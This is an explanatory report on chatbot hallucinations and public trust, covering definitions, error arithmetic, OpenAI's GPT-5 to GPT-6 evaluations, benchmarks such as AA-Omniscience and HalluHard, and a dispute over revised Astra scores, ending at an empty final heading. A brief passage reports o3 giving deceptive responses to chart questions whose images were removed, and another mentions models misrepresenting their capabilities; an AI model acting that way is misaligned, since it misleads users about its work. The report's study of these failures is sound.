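# Hallucination and trust: why public doubt about chatbots outlasts falling error rates, and how users learn when to rely on them

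## What is a hallucination, and what would it mean to trust a chatbot the right amount?

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and their hallucinations have included invented court cases and wrong dates. On several measures, hallucinations have become less common since 2024. Yet the share of Americans who say they can usually trust information from AI barely changed between 2025 and 2026, while use of AI rose.

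That gap could mean that the public hasn't kept up with the improvements. The doubt could also be a sensible response to the errors that remain, or it could have little to do with how people use what a chatbot tells them. Telling these possibilities apart requires clear definitions, because "hallucination" covers several different failures and people use "trust" both for what they believe and for what they do.

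### Where false answers come from

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a short word or part of a word. It uses the question and the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next, adds one of the likelier tokens to the text, and repeats the calculation. Developers set the numbers used in these calculations in a first stage called pretraining. The model predicts the next token throughout an enormous body of text, and after each prediction a training procedure slightly adjusts the numbers to make the actual next token more probable. A second stage, post-training, trains the model to answer questions and follow instructions.

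Nothing in pretraining labels a statement as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language explainer from the company that makes ChatGPT, shows why this matters by contrasting patterns that follow rules with arbitrary facts. Large models rarely make mistakes in spelling or closing brackets because the rules are consistent. But a model can't work out someone's birthday from patterns if the date appears in the training text only once or never. It has still learned what a sentence about a birthday looks like, so it can write a fluent one with the wrong date.

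Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) tried this on their lead author in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind that explainer. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the real date is in the autumn. When they asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, they got three different titles and years, all wrong. The paper also derives a rough lower bound for this sort of error. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

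Researchers disagree about whether this makes hallucination inevitable. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, expects it to persist as long as models work by predicting the next token. OpenAI says it is avoidable because a model can abstain by outputting "I don't know" instead of an answer. OpenAI seems right in principle, because a program that always abstained would never hallucinate, though it would be useless. However, the tests that developers compete on have mostly rewarded guessing.

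A chatbot produces true and false statements by the same procedure, which makes them hard for a reader to tell apart. A wrong date appears where the right one would have, in a sentence that is just as grammatical. Bad spelling and muddled sentences help readers spot a careless human writer, but chatbot answers mostly lack them.

### The word and the objection to it

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a vivid perception with no external stimulus. Computer scientists first used the word for intended output, not errors. *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination* (Mjolsness, 1986) describes a network that generates fingerprint-like patterns to turn a noisy print into a clean one.

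By the late 2010s, "hallucination" had become a term of criticism. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the modern sense to machine translation research, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) later applied "hallucinate" to summary content that is unfaithful to the input document. Both uses depend on comparing the output with a document. Once people began asking models questions without supplying a document, the comparison shifted to the world at large, and many researchers now call any fluent falsehood a hallucination. The Cambridge Dictionary added the AI sense in 2023 and made "hallucinate" its word of the year.

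Many people dislike the term. In the University of Cambridge (2023) announcement of the dictionary entry, the AI ethicist Henry Shevlin called it an evocative verb "implying an agent experiencing a disconnect from reality", and took its popularity as a sign of how readily people ascribe human attributes to AI. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports a philosophical objection from Hicks and colleagues that a model is indifferent to the truth rather than misperceiving it. It also cites a survey by Maleki and colleagues that found no consistent usage across fourteen bibliographic databases.

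The objection is right about the mechanism, and it matters in practice. A chatbot doesn't enter a spell of malfunction when it gives a false answer, but the word "hallucination" suggests that it does, and that an attentive user might notice the spell starting. The word has stuck, though, and if "confabulation" or "error" replaced it, users would still have to decide which answers to believe.

### Different failures under one name

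The clearest case of hallucination is an invented fact. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a test suite from Meta, gives the example of a user who asks about a Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse. No such shop exists, but the model describes its unique collection of novels.

An unfaithful summary is a different kind of error, because the model was given the correct information. Liu and colleagues imagine a news article reporting that a company earned $2.1 billion in a quarter and missed analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion. In the model's summary, the company exceeded expectations. Researchers call this a failure of faithfulness, meaning that the answer doesn't stay within the source text the model was given. Unlike the bookstore error, this one can be caught by anyone who rereads the article.

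Whether outdated facts count as hallucinations is more contentious. Suppose a model's training text ends in September 2023. After the 2024 Paris Games, a user asks about the latest Summer Olympics, and the model names Tokyo. Bang and colleagues argue that this is not a hallucination, because the answer agrees with the training data. They reserve the word for output that is inconsistent with the training data or with text the user supplied, and treat truth about the world separately, as "factuality". They make this distinction largely because the remedies differ. A model can avoid inventing things by declining to answer, but it needs new information, for instance from a web search, to correct an outdated answer. They accept an odd consequence of their definition. If a document says the 2024 Games took place on Mars and the user asks where the document says they were held, "Paris" is a hallucination,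 although it is true.

Chatbots can also make mistakes of reasoning when they aren't missing any facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, and other chatbots of the time gave answers as high as 7. Kalai and colleagues count these answers as hallucinations because they contradict the user's prompt. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, don't want the word used for planning errors that can occur even when a model's picture of the situation is accurate.

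One sentence can even fall on both sides of the line. Liu and colleagues describe a model that receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call that a hallucination, since it contradicts the passage; a researcher who works on general questions might not, since it is true. Their remedy is that anyone who counts hallucinations should first specify three things:

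- what counts as the truth (a document, a database, the real world);
- how much of it the model could see;
- which source wins when two of them conflict.

An answer then contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. The error rate also depends on whether we count answers or claims. If an answer makes ten claims and one is false, the error rate is 100% by answers but 10% by claims. A headline about hallucinations falling by 40% means very little unless readers know which rate fell and what standard of truth was used.

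Most people do not make these distinctions. In the Cambridge Dictionary's definition, an AI hallucinates when it "produces false information". For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in the winter of 2024–25. Of the 187 who used language models, 82% had heard of hallucinations and 68% said they had met one. More than half of those who had met one said they recognised hallucinations by their poor quality, and one respondent described answers that were "inconsistent or simply wrong". The researchers recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, so the percentages are weak evidence about the general public, but the loose usage is probably typical.

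Users can reasonably call other kinds of errors hallucinations too. In February 2025, as Shao recounts, Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results, repeated as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. This arguably was not a hallucination by the *HalluLens* definition, since the summary matched the page it drew on, but it still gave the person searching a false answer. So a model can improve a great deal on a test of one kind of failure while its users keep encountering other kinds and calling them all hallucinations.

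### Trust and reliance

Engineers had to consider how far people should trust machines long before chatbots existed. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See in *Human Factors*, drew on research about autopilots, ships and factory controls. It defines trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. With a chatbot, this mostly means believing that its answers are correct. Reliance is a behaviour, such as a pilot leaving an autopilot on, or a chatbot user acting on an answer or adopting it as their own view.

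Trust, they write, "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. Workload, self-confidence and effort also affect it. An operator may trust a system and still leave it off because engaging it takes too long. Conversely, someone who thinks a chatbot's answer has a one in four chance of being wrong may use it anyway if checking would take an hour and a mistake would do little harm.

People do not always distinguish trust from reliance when they describe themselves. One respondent in the survey by Ryser and colleagues said they trusted the information 100% "if it's ok to be wrong", but more like 70–80% if it has to be correct. Taken literally, this cannot be a belief about accuracy, because the stakes do not change whether a given answer is right. The respondent may ask harder questions when more depends on the answers, but more likely they were describing how readily they rely on an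 answer and calling it trust.

People can rely on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See call the first error misuse and the second disuse. For chatbots, the corresponding terms are overreliance, which means accepting wrong answers, and underreliance, which means rejecting correct ones.

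Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See add two properties that get less attention. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in the machine's capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the machine as a whole. Someone who trusts a chatbot equally on French grammar and on obscure case law has low specificity, whatever their average level of trust.

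If public trust stayed flat while models improved a lot, that would show poor resolution. Trust would not necessarily be too low now, because it may have been too high to begin with.

### Trusting the right amount, and trusting the right answers

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 90 of which are right, and a user accepts 90 of the 100 at random. The user has a 90% chance of accepting each answer, whether it is right or wrong, so on average they accept 81 of the 90 right answers and 9 of the 10 wrong ones.

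| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Rejected | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

This user is perfectly calibrated by the usual measure, because the model is right 90% of the time and the user accepts 90% of its answers. But out of 100 answers, the user accepts nine of the ten wrong ones and rejects nine correct ones. Of the accepted answers, 10% are wrong, the same as if the user had picked them at random. The user makes 18 wrong decisions, while accepting every answer would have led to 10.

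Whether accepting everything is also the better policy depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If rejecting a right answer does one unit of harm and accepting a wrong one does *k* units, then accepting everything does 10*k* units of harm, rejecting everything does 90, and accepting 90 answers at random does 9*k* + 9 on average. Accepting everything is best if *k* is below 9, and rejecting everything is best if *k* is above 9. Accepting 90 at random is never better than both, so a user who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones gains nothing by being suspicious some of the time.

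This user lacks discrimination, the ability to tell the model's correct answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a second user also accepts 90 answers, of which 88 are right and 2 are wrong. The overall level of trust is the same, but the second user accepts 98% of the right answers and only 20% of the wrong ones, rejecting eight of the ten errors. The first user accepted 90% of each.

Knowing which kinds of question a model handles badly helps a user a little. Suppose 60 of the 100 questions are everyday ones, all answered correctly, and 40 are obscure, with 30 answered correctly. A user who accepts all of the everyday answers and a random 30 of the obscure ones still accepts 90 in total, but catches 2.5 errors on average instead of one. To do much better without rejecting most of the good obscure answers, the user needs some way to judge individual answers. Finding out whether people can learn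 to do that takes experiments rather than polls, because all three of these users would truthfully tell a pollster that they accept 90% of the chatbot's answers.

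## Do language models make fewer factual errors than they used to?

Newer models usually make fewer factual errors than older ones, and sometimes far fewer, on tests that ask both the same questions and grade their answers the same way. OpenAI has published a series of these comparisons since August 2025. The first used questions much like those people ordinarily ask ChatGPT. It is still the best guide to everyday use, because most of the later ones used questions chosen for their difficulty.

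### ChatGPT before and after GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 in two main versions. One, gpt-5-main, answers quickly and succeeded GPT-4o. The other, gpt-5-thinking, works through a problem in writing before it answers and succeeded o3, an earlier reasoning model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the testing and safety document published with the release, describes how the company compared the four models. Each model answered prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web search available, as it is by default in ChatGPT. Another language model, also with web access, then extracted the factual claims from each answer and identified minor and major errors.

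OpenAI reported these results:

| | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with any factual error | 12.9% | 9.6% | 12.7% | 4.5% |
| Answers with at least one major error | 20.6% | 11.6% | 22.0% | 4.8% |
| Correct claims per answer | 6.8 | 5.9 | 7.7 | 7.2 |

The share of answers with major errors fell from about one in five to about one in nine among the quick models, and from more than one in five to about one in 21 among the reasoning models.

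The last row matters because a model can reduce its errors by making fewer claims. GPT-4o's figures imply roughly 7.8 claims per answer, one of them wrong. For gpt-5-main, they imply about 6.5 claims, 0.6 of them wrong. Wrong claims per answer fell by nearly 40%, but the share of claims that were wrong fell by only 26%. Correct claims per answer also fell, by 13%. The newer reasoning model did better, making about 70% fewer wrong claims than o3 and only 6% fewer correct ones.

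The reliability of these numbers depends on the grader. OpenAI had people judge the extracted claims independently, and their judgments matched the grader's 75% of the time. Staff who inspected the disagreements found that the grader tended to catch real errors that the people had missed. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check covered only claims that the grader had extracted, so it could not reveal errors in claims the grader had overlooked. Disagreement on a quarter of claims is also large relative to error rates of 4.5% to 12.9%, so the reported rates could easily be several percentage points too high or too low. The comparisons between models are more reliable because the same grader marked every model. It would have to be much more lenient towards gpt-5-thinking than towards o3 to produce such a large gap by itself.

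A second test used public prompts from LongFact, which asks for detailed answers about people, places and concepts, and FActScore, which asks for biographies of notable people. The o3 model graded each answer by listing the relevant claims, checking them on the web in batches of ten, and marking each one true, false or unsure. Although o3 was grading some of its own answers, it found more than five times as many errors in them as in those from gpt-5-thinking. With search on, the highest share of wrong claims that OpenAI recorded for any of the five reasoning models was 5.7%, which puts gpt-5-thinking at about 1%. On ordinary ChatGPT prompts, the same model got 4.5% of its claims wrong. ChatGPT's users ask about many things that the web covers less well than the lives of notable people.

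### The 2026 models and their harder tests

OpenAI's comparisons in 2026 use three groups of questions on which its models are especially likely to fail: difficult medical, legal and financial questions, which the company calls high-stakes; conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors; and real ChatGPT conversations that involve many facts.

| Release | New model | Compared with | Questions | Reported fall in errors |
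|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | High-stakes | 52.5% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | User-flagged | 37.3% |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.5 Instant | High-stakes | over 60% |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.5 Instant | User-flagged and fact-heavy | about 30% |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 Instant | All three | about 60% |

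The May figures come from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), the launch announcement for a model that became the default for every ChatGPT user. They are percentage reductions in hallucinated or inaccurate claims, published without the underlying rates. A 52.5% fall could be from 40% of claims to 19%, or from 4% to 1.9%. OpenAI also describes the new model's answers as tighter, so if the company counted wrong claims per answer, shorter answers may account for part of the drop.

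One of the announcement's examples shows partial improvement. A user asks whether some algebra looks right, and it contains a mistake in rearranging the equation. GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant both begin by telling the user that the work is correct, so someone who read only the first line of either response would be misled. GPT-5.3 Instant then finds that the answer doesn't fit and wrongly concludes that the equation has no real solution. GPT-5.5 Instant tests the answer, finds the mistake and solves the equation correctly.

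The August figures are from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). OpenAI warns there that the three sets of questions do not measure how often ChatGPT is wrong in ordinary use. They help researchers detect differences between models that would not show up on a test every model nearly passes.

Using user-flagged questions also favours newer models. If two equally accurate models each got a random 10% of questions wrong, independently of each other, the second would get 90% right on a test made up only of the first's mistakes and look far better. The bias in OpenAI's test is probably much smaller, since the flagged conversations come from more than one earlier model and some questions are hard for all models. But a 37% fall on such a test may correspond to a smaller fall on other questions.

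GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations that users had flagged, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It is also less likely to repeat the specific error the user reported, which is worth measuring separately because a model can avoid a known mistake and still make a new one. The gains were largest when the models had little time to reason. OpenAI found the same pattern when it compared two cheaper models released later that month, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with their GPT-5.6 counterparts.

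Not every release has reduced errors. Aigazine, an AI news site, cites figures from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 system card showing that the share of answers with at least one major error rose from 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking to 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, then fell to 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Users who thought ChatGPT had become less accurate after the GPT-5.1 release could therefore have been right.

### Why the percentages cannot be multiplied

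Nobody has measured the total fall in errors from GPT-5.3 Instant to Astra, and multiplying the reductions reported for each model gives only an untested estimate. If GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer errors than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol made 60% fewer again, 19% of the original errors would remain. Astra's launch figures, which show a fall of about two thirds from GPT-5.6 Sol, would bring that below 7%, a 93% reduction in a few months.

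The biggest obstacle to measuring progress is that the error rate on hard questions can fall much faster than the overall rate. If 90% of what people ask is easy and a model gets 2% of it wrong, while the other 10% is hard and the model gets 40% of that wrong, its overall error rate is 5.8%. If two successive models each halve the error rate on hard questions and do no better on easy ones, a test made of hard questions would show a 75% fall in errors. The overall rate would fall by 52%, to 2.8%.

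The comparisons also count different things. *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (van Weelie, 2026) first reports that Sol makes about 68% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, and then that 68% fewer of its responses contain at least one error. But a model that cut every faulty answer from three errors to one would make 67% fewer errors while giving just as many faulty answers.

Even the same model's score changes between tests. In August 2025 OpenAI found errors in 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims and major errors in 4.8% of its answers. In the GPT-5.2 figures that Aigazine reports, the corresponding numbers for GPT-5 Thinking are 1.1% and 7.3%. The first rate fell by three quarters while the second rose by half, so the questions, the grading or the version of the model must have changed. GPT-5.2 Thinking's 5.8% is better than the 7.3% its predecessor scored on the same test,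 but it would look worse if compared with the older 4.8%.

Finally, the same name can refer to different versions of a model. In its launch post, OpenAI compared Astra with the version of GPT-5.6 Sol available to developers and in its coding and work products. The version in ordinary ChatGPT chats is slightly different.

### The Astra figures that changed after publication

The two-thirds fall comes from OpenAI's launch post of 3 September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, which reports scores of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark". In the *Fortune* article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) used archived copies of the page to show that these scores changed twice in about a day.

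Copies saved between 2:23 and 3:11 that afternoon, Eastern time, listed Astra at 4.2%. OpenAI had taken the post down soon after first publishing it, for reasons it would not disclose but said were unrelated to the scores. A copy from 5:20, when the post was widely available again, listed Astra at 2% and Sol at 9.4%. OpenAI had restored the original figures by the time the article appeared the following evening. Some other scores also changed, several in Astra's favour, though revised scores on a health test favoured two of Anthropic's models.

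An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that "most evaluations have noise within a few percentage points", depending on the model version, the software around it and the run. The company said its fixes were meant to give the best estimate of how the available model performs. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by late changes but wanted companies to disclose what changed in the test whenever they revise a score. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more critical, saying that OpenAI gives "barely any details about the evaluation" and leaves out the number of questions.

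OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and it is also a reason to put little weight on the exact figures. A change of 2.2 points would hardly matter to a score of 80%, but here it halved the result. The reported improvement over Sol rose from 66% to 79%, then returned to 66%. Outsiders can't work out how much the score would vary by chance without knowing how many questions the test contains.

The benchmark may not measure errors about the world. OpenAI lists it under "Alignment", next to tests of whether the model respects restrictions. Elsewhere in the post, the company describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation", on which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent what it can do. A chatbot would make this kind of error if it offered to send an email without having an email account to use. The ratio of 12.2 to 4.2 is 2.9, so the two descriptions could well refer to the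 same test. If they do, 4.2% is not the share of Astra's answers that contain a false fact. The user-flagged test in the system card is better evidence that Astra is more accurate.

### News questions, judged by journalists

All the figures so far come from a company testing its own products with an automated grader. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published in October 2025 by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, used journalists as graders instead. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put questions about the news to free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They assessed about 3,000 answers in 14 languages for accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the answer separated opinion from fact.

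They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, but that figure includes more than factual errors. Sourcing was the most common fault, with serious problems such as missing or misleading attributions in 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing.

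The accuracy figure is close to the 20.6% that OpenAI found for GPT-4o. The agreement is partly luck, since the questions, languages and products differed. Still, human experts with no stake in selling the chatbots and OpenAI's automated grader both found serious factual errors in about one in five answers from consumer chatbots of that period. This makes it harder to dismiss OpenAI's starting figure as too high or too low.

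The study is much less informative about later models, because the broadcasters collected the answers in May and June 2025, before GPT-5 was released. They found some improvement over an earlier round the BBC had run alone, but errors were still common.

### What brought the errors down

Web search is the most obvious way to reduce factual errors, because a model can look up a date it never learned. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5 specifically to browse effectively. But search can also introduce errors, as when Google's AI Overview repeated an April Fool's story about computers powered by bees.

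Models' accuracy without web search improved much less. OpenAI measured it with SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers. GPT-4o answered 44% correctly and gpt-5-main 46%, while o3 answered 54% correctly and gpt-5-thinking 55%. Even gpt-5-thinking got 40% of the questions wrong, about eight times the share of its ChatGPT answers that contained a major error.

This seems to conflict with the LongFact and FActScore results, where gpt-5-thinking's error rate was less than a fifth of o3's even without search. The likely explanation is that a model can choose which facts to include in a long answer. When writing a biography, it can leave out a birthday it is likely to get wrong, but when asked only for the birthday, it must either guess or abstain. Models have probably become better at leaving out doubtful facts, without recalling many more facts correctly.

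Reasoning before answering also reduces errors, but only with the right training. On ChatGPT prompts, o3 made major errors in 22.0% of answers, slightly more than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length. o3's successor, gpt-5-thinking, made them in 4.8%. Extra reasoning lets a model check a claim or search again. It can also produce a longer answer with more claims that could be wrong, and o3 made the most claims per answer of the four models.

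Declining to answer reduced errors most clearly in the small models. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered almost every question, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer about half the questions and got 22% right and only 26% wrong. A leaderboard that counted only correct answers would still have ranked o4-mini higher. Kalai and colleagues criticized this kind of scoring because it rewards guessing.

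OpenAI encouraged this behaviour by giving models tasks they could not complete and rewarding them for admitting it. When staff removed the images from a set of questions about charts, OpenAI classed 87% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 9% of gpt-5-thinking's. But on AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that lack a proper answer, gpt-5-thinking still abstained in only 53% of the cases where it should have, up from 44% for o3.

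### Who gets the better models

Most of these improvements reached free users, but often in a weaker form. When GPT-5 launched, ChatGPT switched users to a smaller version once they hit their usage limits. GPT-5.5 Instant went to everyone in May 2026. In the August update, GPT-5.6 Luna became the default for free users and subscribers to the cheaper Go plan, while Plus and Pro subscribers got GPT-5.6 Sol.

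OpenAI compared both models with GPT-5.5 Instant on the same questions, so these percentages are comparable. On high-stakes questions, the two models improved by similar amounts. On fact-heavy and user-flagged questions, Luna's error rate was about 70% of GPT-5.5 Instant's and Sol's was about 40%, so a free user could expect roughly 1.75 times as many errors as a paying one. OpenAI ran its safety tests for this release at the lowest reasoning settings to reflect the vast majority of use. The scores in Astra's launch post, by contrast, are the best each model achieved at any setting.

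The gap between free and paid models widens or narrows with each release. In June 2026, OpenAI rated its free default model about level with its most advanced ones on the company's health tests, as Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*. In August, Sol scored 54.0 out of 100 and Luna, the free model, scored 44.1 on a health test built around clinicians' work, while on the more general version they scored 55.0 and 53.3. These tests grade the quality and safety of an answer as well as its facts, but the scores suggest that the free model falls further behind on specialist questions than on the kind most people ask. Astra then launched for paying users only, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* presented those two models as a way to bring its advances in factuality to faster and cheaper products.

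### How large is the fall for an ordinary user?

The best-supported figure for ChatGPT's default model is from August 2025, when the share of answers with serious errors fell by 44%, from about one in five to one in nine. The 2026 results suggest a substantial further drop, so errors have probably fallen by more than half since GPT-4o for free users, and by more for subscribers who use the reasoning models. These totals are estimates, because the 2026 tests were too selective to yield a rate for ordinary conversations and some of the models were not compared with each other.

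A fall of this size would be less noticeable than it sounds. Suppose a person reads 20 answers, each with the same independent chance of containing a major error. At GPT-4o's rate, they would get about four faulty answers on average, and the chance of at least one would be 99%. At gpt-5-main's rate, they would get two or three, and the chance of at least one would still be 92%. At gpt-5-thinking's rate, they would get about one, and the chance of at least one would be 63%. The rate would have to drop below 3.4% for most people to get through 20 answers without a major error.

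In practice, errors cluster by topic, so people who ask about recipes will see fewer than these calculations suggest, and people who ask about obscure case law will see more. But a user who judges chatbots by whether they ever make a serious error would have had almost as much reason for doubt after the first improvement as before it.

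## Why can one model have both a low and a high hallucination rate?

In 2025 GPT-5 had an error rate of 4.5% on one test and a hallucination rate of 81% on another, and both figures were correct. The 4.5% is OpenAI's figure for the share of wrong claims in answers to typical ChatGPT prompts, with web search on. The 81% comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The test used hard questions, did not let GPT-5 search, and divided its wrong answers by something other than the total number of answers.

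So two hallucination rates can differ because the tasks differ or because the arithmetic does, and headlines rarely say which.

### What each test asks a model to do

The lowest published rates come from tests of summarising. Vectara, a company that sells AI search software, gives a model a document and asks for a summary using only that document. A second model then checks each summary against its document, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that the document doesn't support. In October 2025 the test used about 831 news documents, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had a rate of 0.7%, according to The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate*. Only a specialised model from AntGroup did better, at 0.6%.

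This test measures faithfulness. A model can pass with almost no knowledge of the subject, because the document contains everything it needs. It can also pass by repeating an error in the document. The 2025 scores are out of date. Vectara had moved to a new set of documents by May 2026, the date of the leaderboard snapshot used by the blog of CodingFleet, a software vendor, and many recent models had no score on the new set yet.

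HalluHard, which Fan, Delsad and colleagues published in early 2026, is much closer to how a professional might use a chatbot. It consists of multi-turn conversations about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and programming. The model has to cite sources for its factual claims, and an automated judge finds the sources and checks whether they support them. Citing a real paper that doesn't support the claim counts as a failure, just as citing an invented one does. The best system in the original study, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still had a hallucination rate of about 30%. Stronger models have appeared since, so the figure reflects the test's difficulty more than current performance.

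Google DeepMind (2025) combined separate tests of this kind into one suite, FACTS, which scores models on recalling facts, using search, staying within a supplied text and answering questions about images. Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the search questions but only 35% fewer on the recall questions. A headline about Gemini's improved factuality could truthfully have used either number.

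### How AA-Omniscience works

AA-Omniscience tests what models can recall without documents or search. For the original version, a software agent wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative publications on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and tried them on models from many developers to make sure the final set was hard enough. The models' instructions are to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

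One question asks for the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. Another language model does the grading and puts each response into one of four categories:

- correct, such as "24.8";
- partly correct, such as "25", which is accurate but not precise enough;
- incorrect, such as "28.0";
- not attempted, such as a reply that the model isn't certain without checking a table.

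The company reports three scores based on these categories:

- **Accuracy** = correct / all questions
- **Hallucination rate** = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)
- **Net score** = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right, which also include those it answers partially or not at all. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means the model gave as many wrong answers as right ones.

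When Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that a program that abstained on every question would have scored exactly zero and come fourth. Its hallucination rate would also have been 0%. In September 2026 MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 1%. A low rate may mean that a model knows a lot and recognises what it doesn't know, or just that it seldom answers.

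Artificial Analysis changed the benchmark in October 2026. It dropped questions that had become too easy, removed the 600 it had made public, added new ones and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. The new version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions. The company warns against comparing scores across the two versions. Most models score lower on version 1.1 because its questions are harder, so a chart that joined the two would wrongly suggest that the models had become worse.

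### A 70% rate with 22 wrong answers in 100

On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results page, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model, at 68%, and a net score of 46. The net score is right answers minus wrong ones, so Fable must have given about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions and declined or partly answered the other 10. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 32 questions Fable didn't get right, which is 22 / 32, or about 69%.

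Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. To get both numbers, it must have answered about 59 of every 100 questions correctly and about 5 incorrectly.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% |

(The second row adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

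Fable's rate of roughly 70% means that when it doesn't get a question right, it usually gives a wrong answer instead of declining. Users should care about that, but it doesn't mean that seven in ten of all its answers are false. On this test the share is a little over two in ten, and Fable gives more right answers than any other model.

To decide whether to believe an answer, a user needs to know what share of the model's answers are wrong, which neither number measures exactly. Questions the model declined don't count towards this share, because the user already has an answer. Excluding partial answers, the share is about 24% for Fable (22 out of 90) and 7% for Carbon.

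Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions in the original version of the benchmark and got 67.2% right, with a hallucination rate of 72.6%. These figures imply 67.2 right answers, 23.8 wrong, 2.4 partly right and 6.6 declined per 100 questions. Its predecessor, Fable 5, had an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%, which implies 22.0 wrong answers per 100. The hallucination rate rose by nine percentage points, while wrong answers rose by fewer than two per 100 questions.

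Part of that jump comes from the denominator, which shrinks as a model learns more. Fable 5.1 got 68 answers right and 22 wrong on the new version. If it learned the answer to one question that it now declines, it would have 69 right answers and still 22 wrong, but its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 71%.

Gemini 4 Argon is the opposite case, with the lowest rate on version 1.1, at 4%. Whatever its accuracy, it gave at most about 4 wrong answers per 100 questions. If it got around half the questions right, it gave about 2 wrong answers per 100.

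The same arithmetic explains part of the gap between GPT-5's two scores. It answered 39% of the original questions correctly, and its 81% hallucination rate applies only to the other 61%, so it got about 49% of all questions wrong. The remaining drop to 4.5% comes from using everyday prompts instead of questions for experts, allowing web search, and counting claims instead of whole answers.

### Published misreadings

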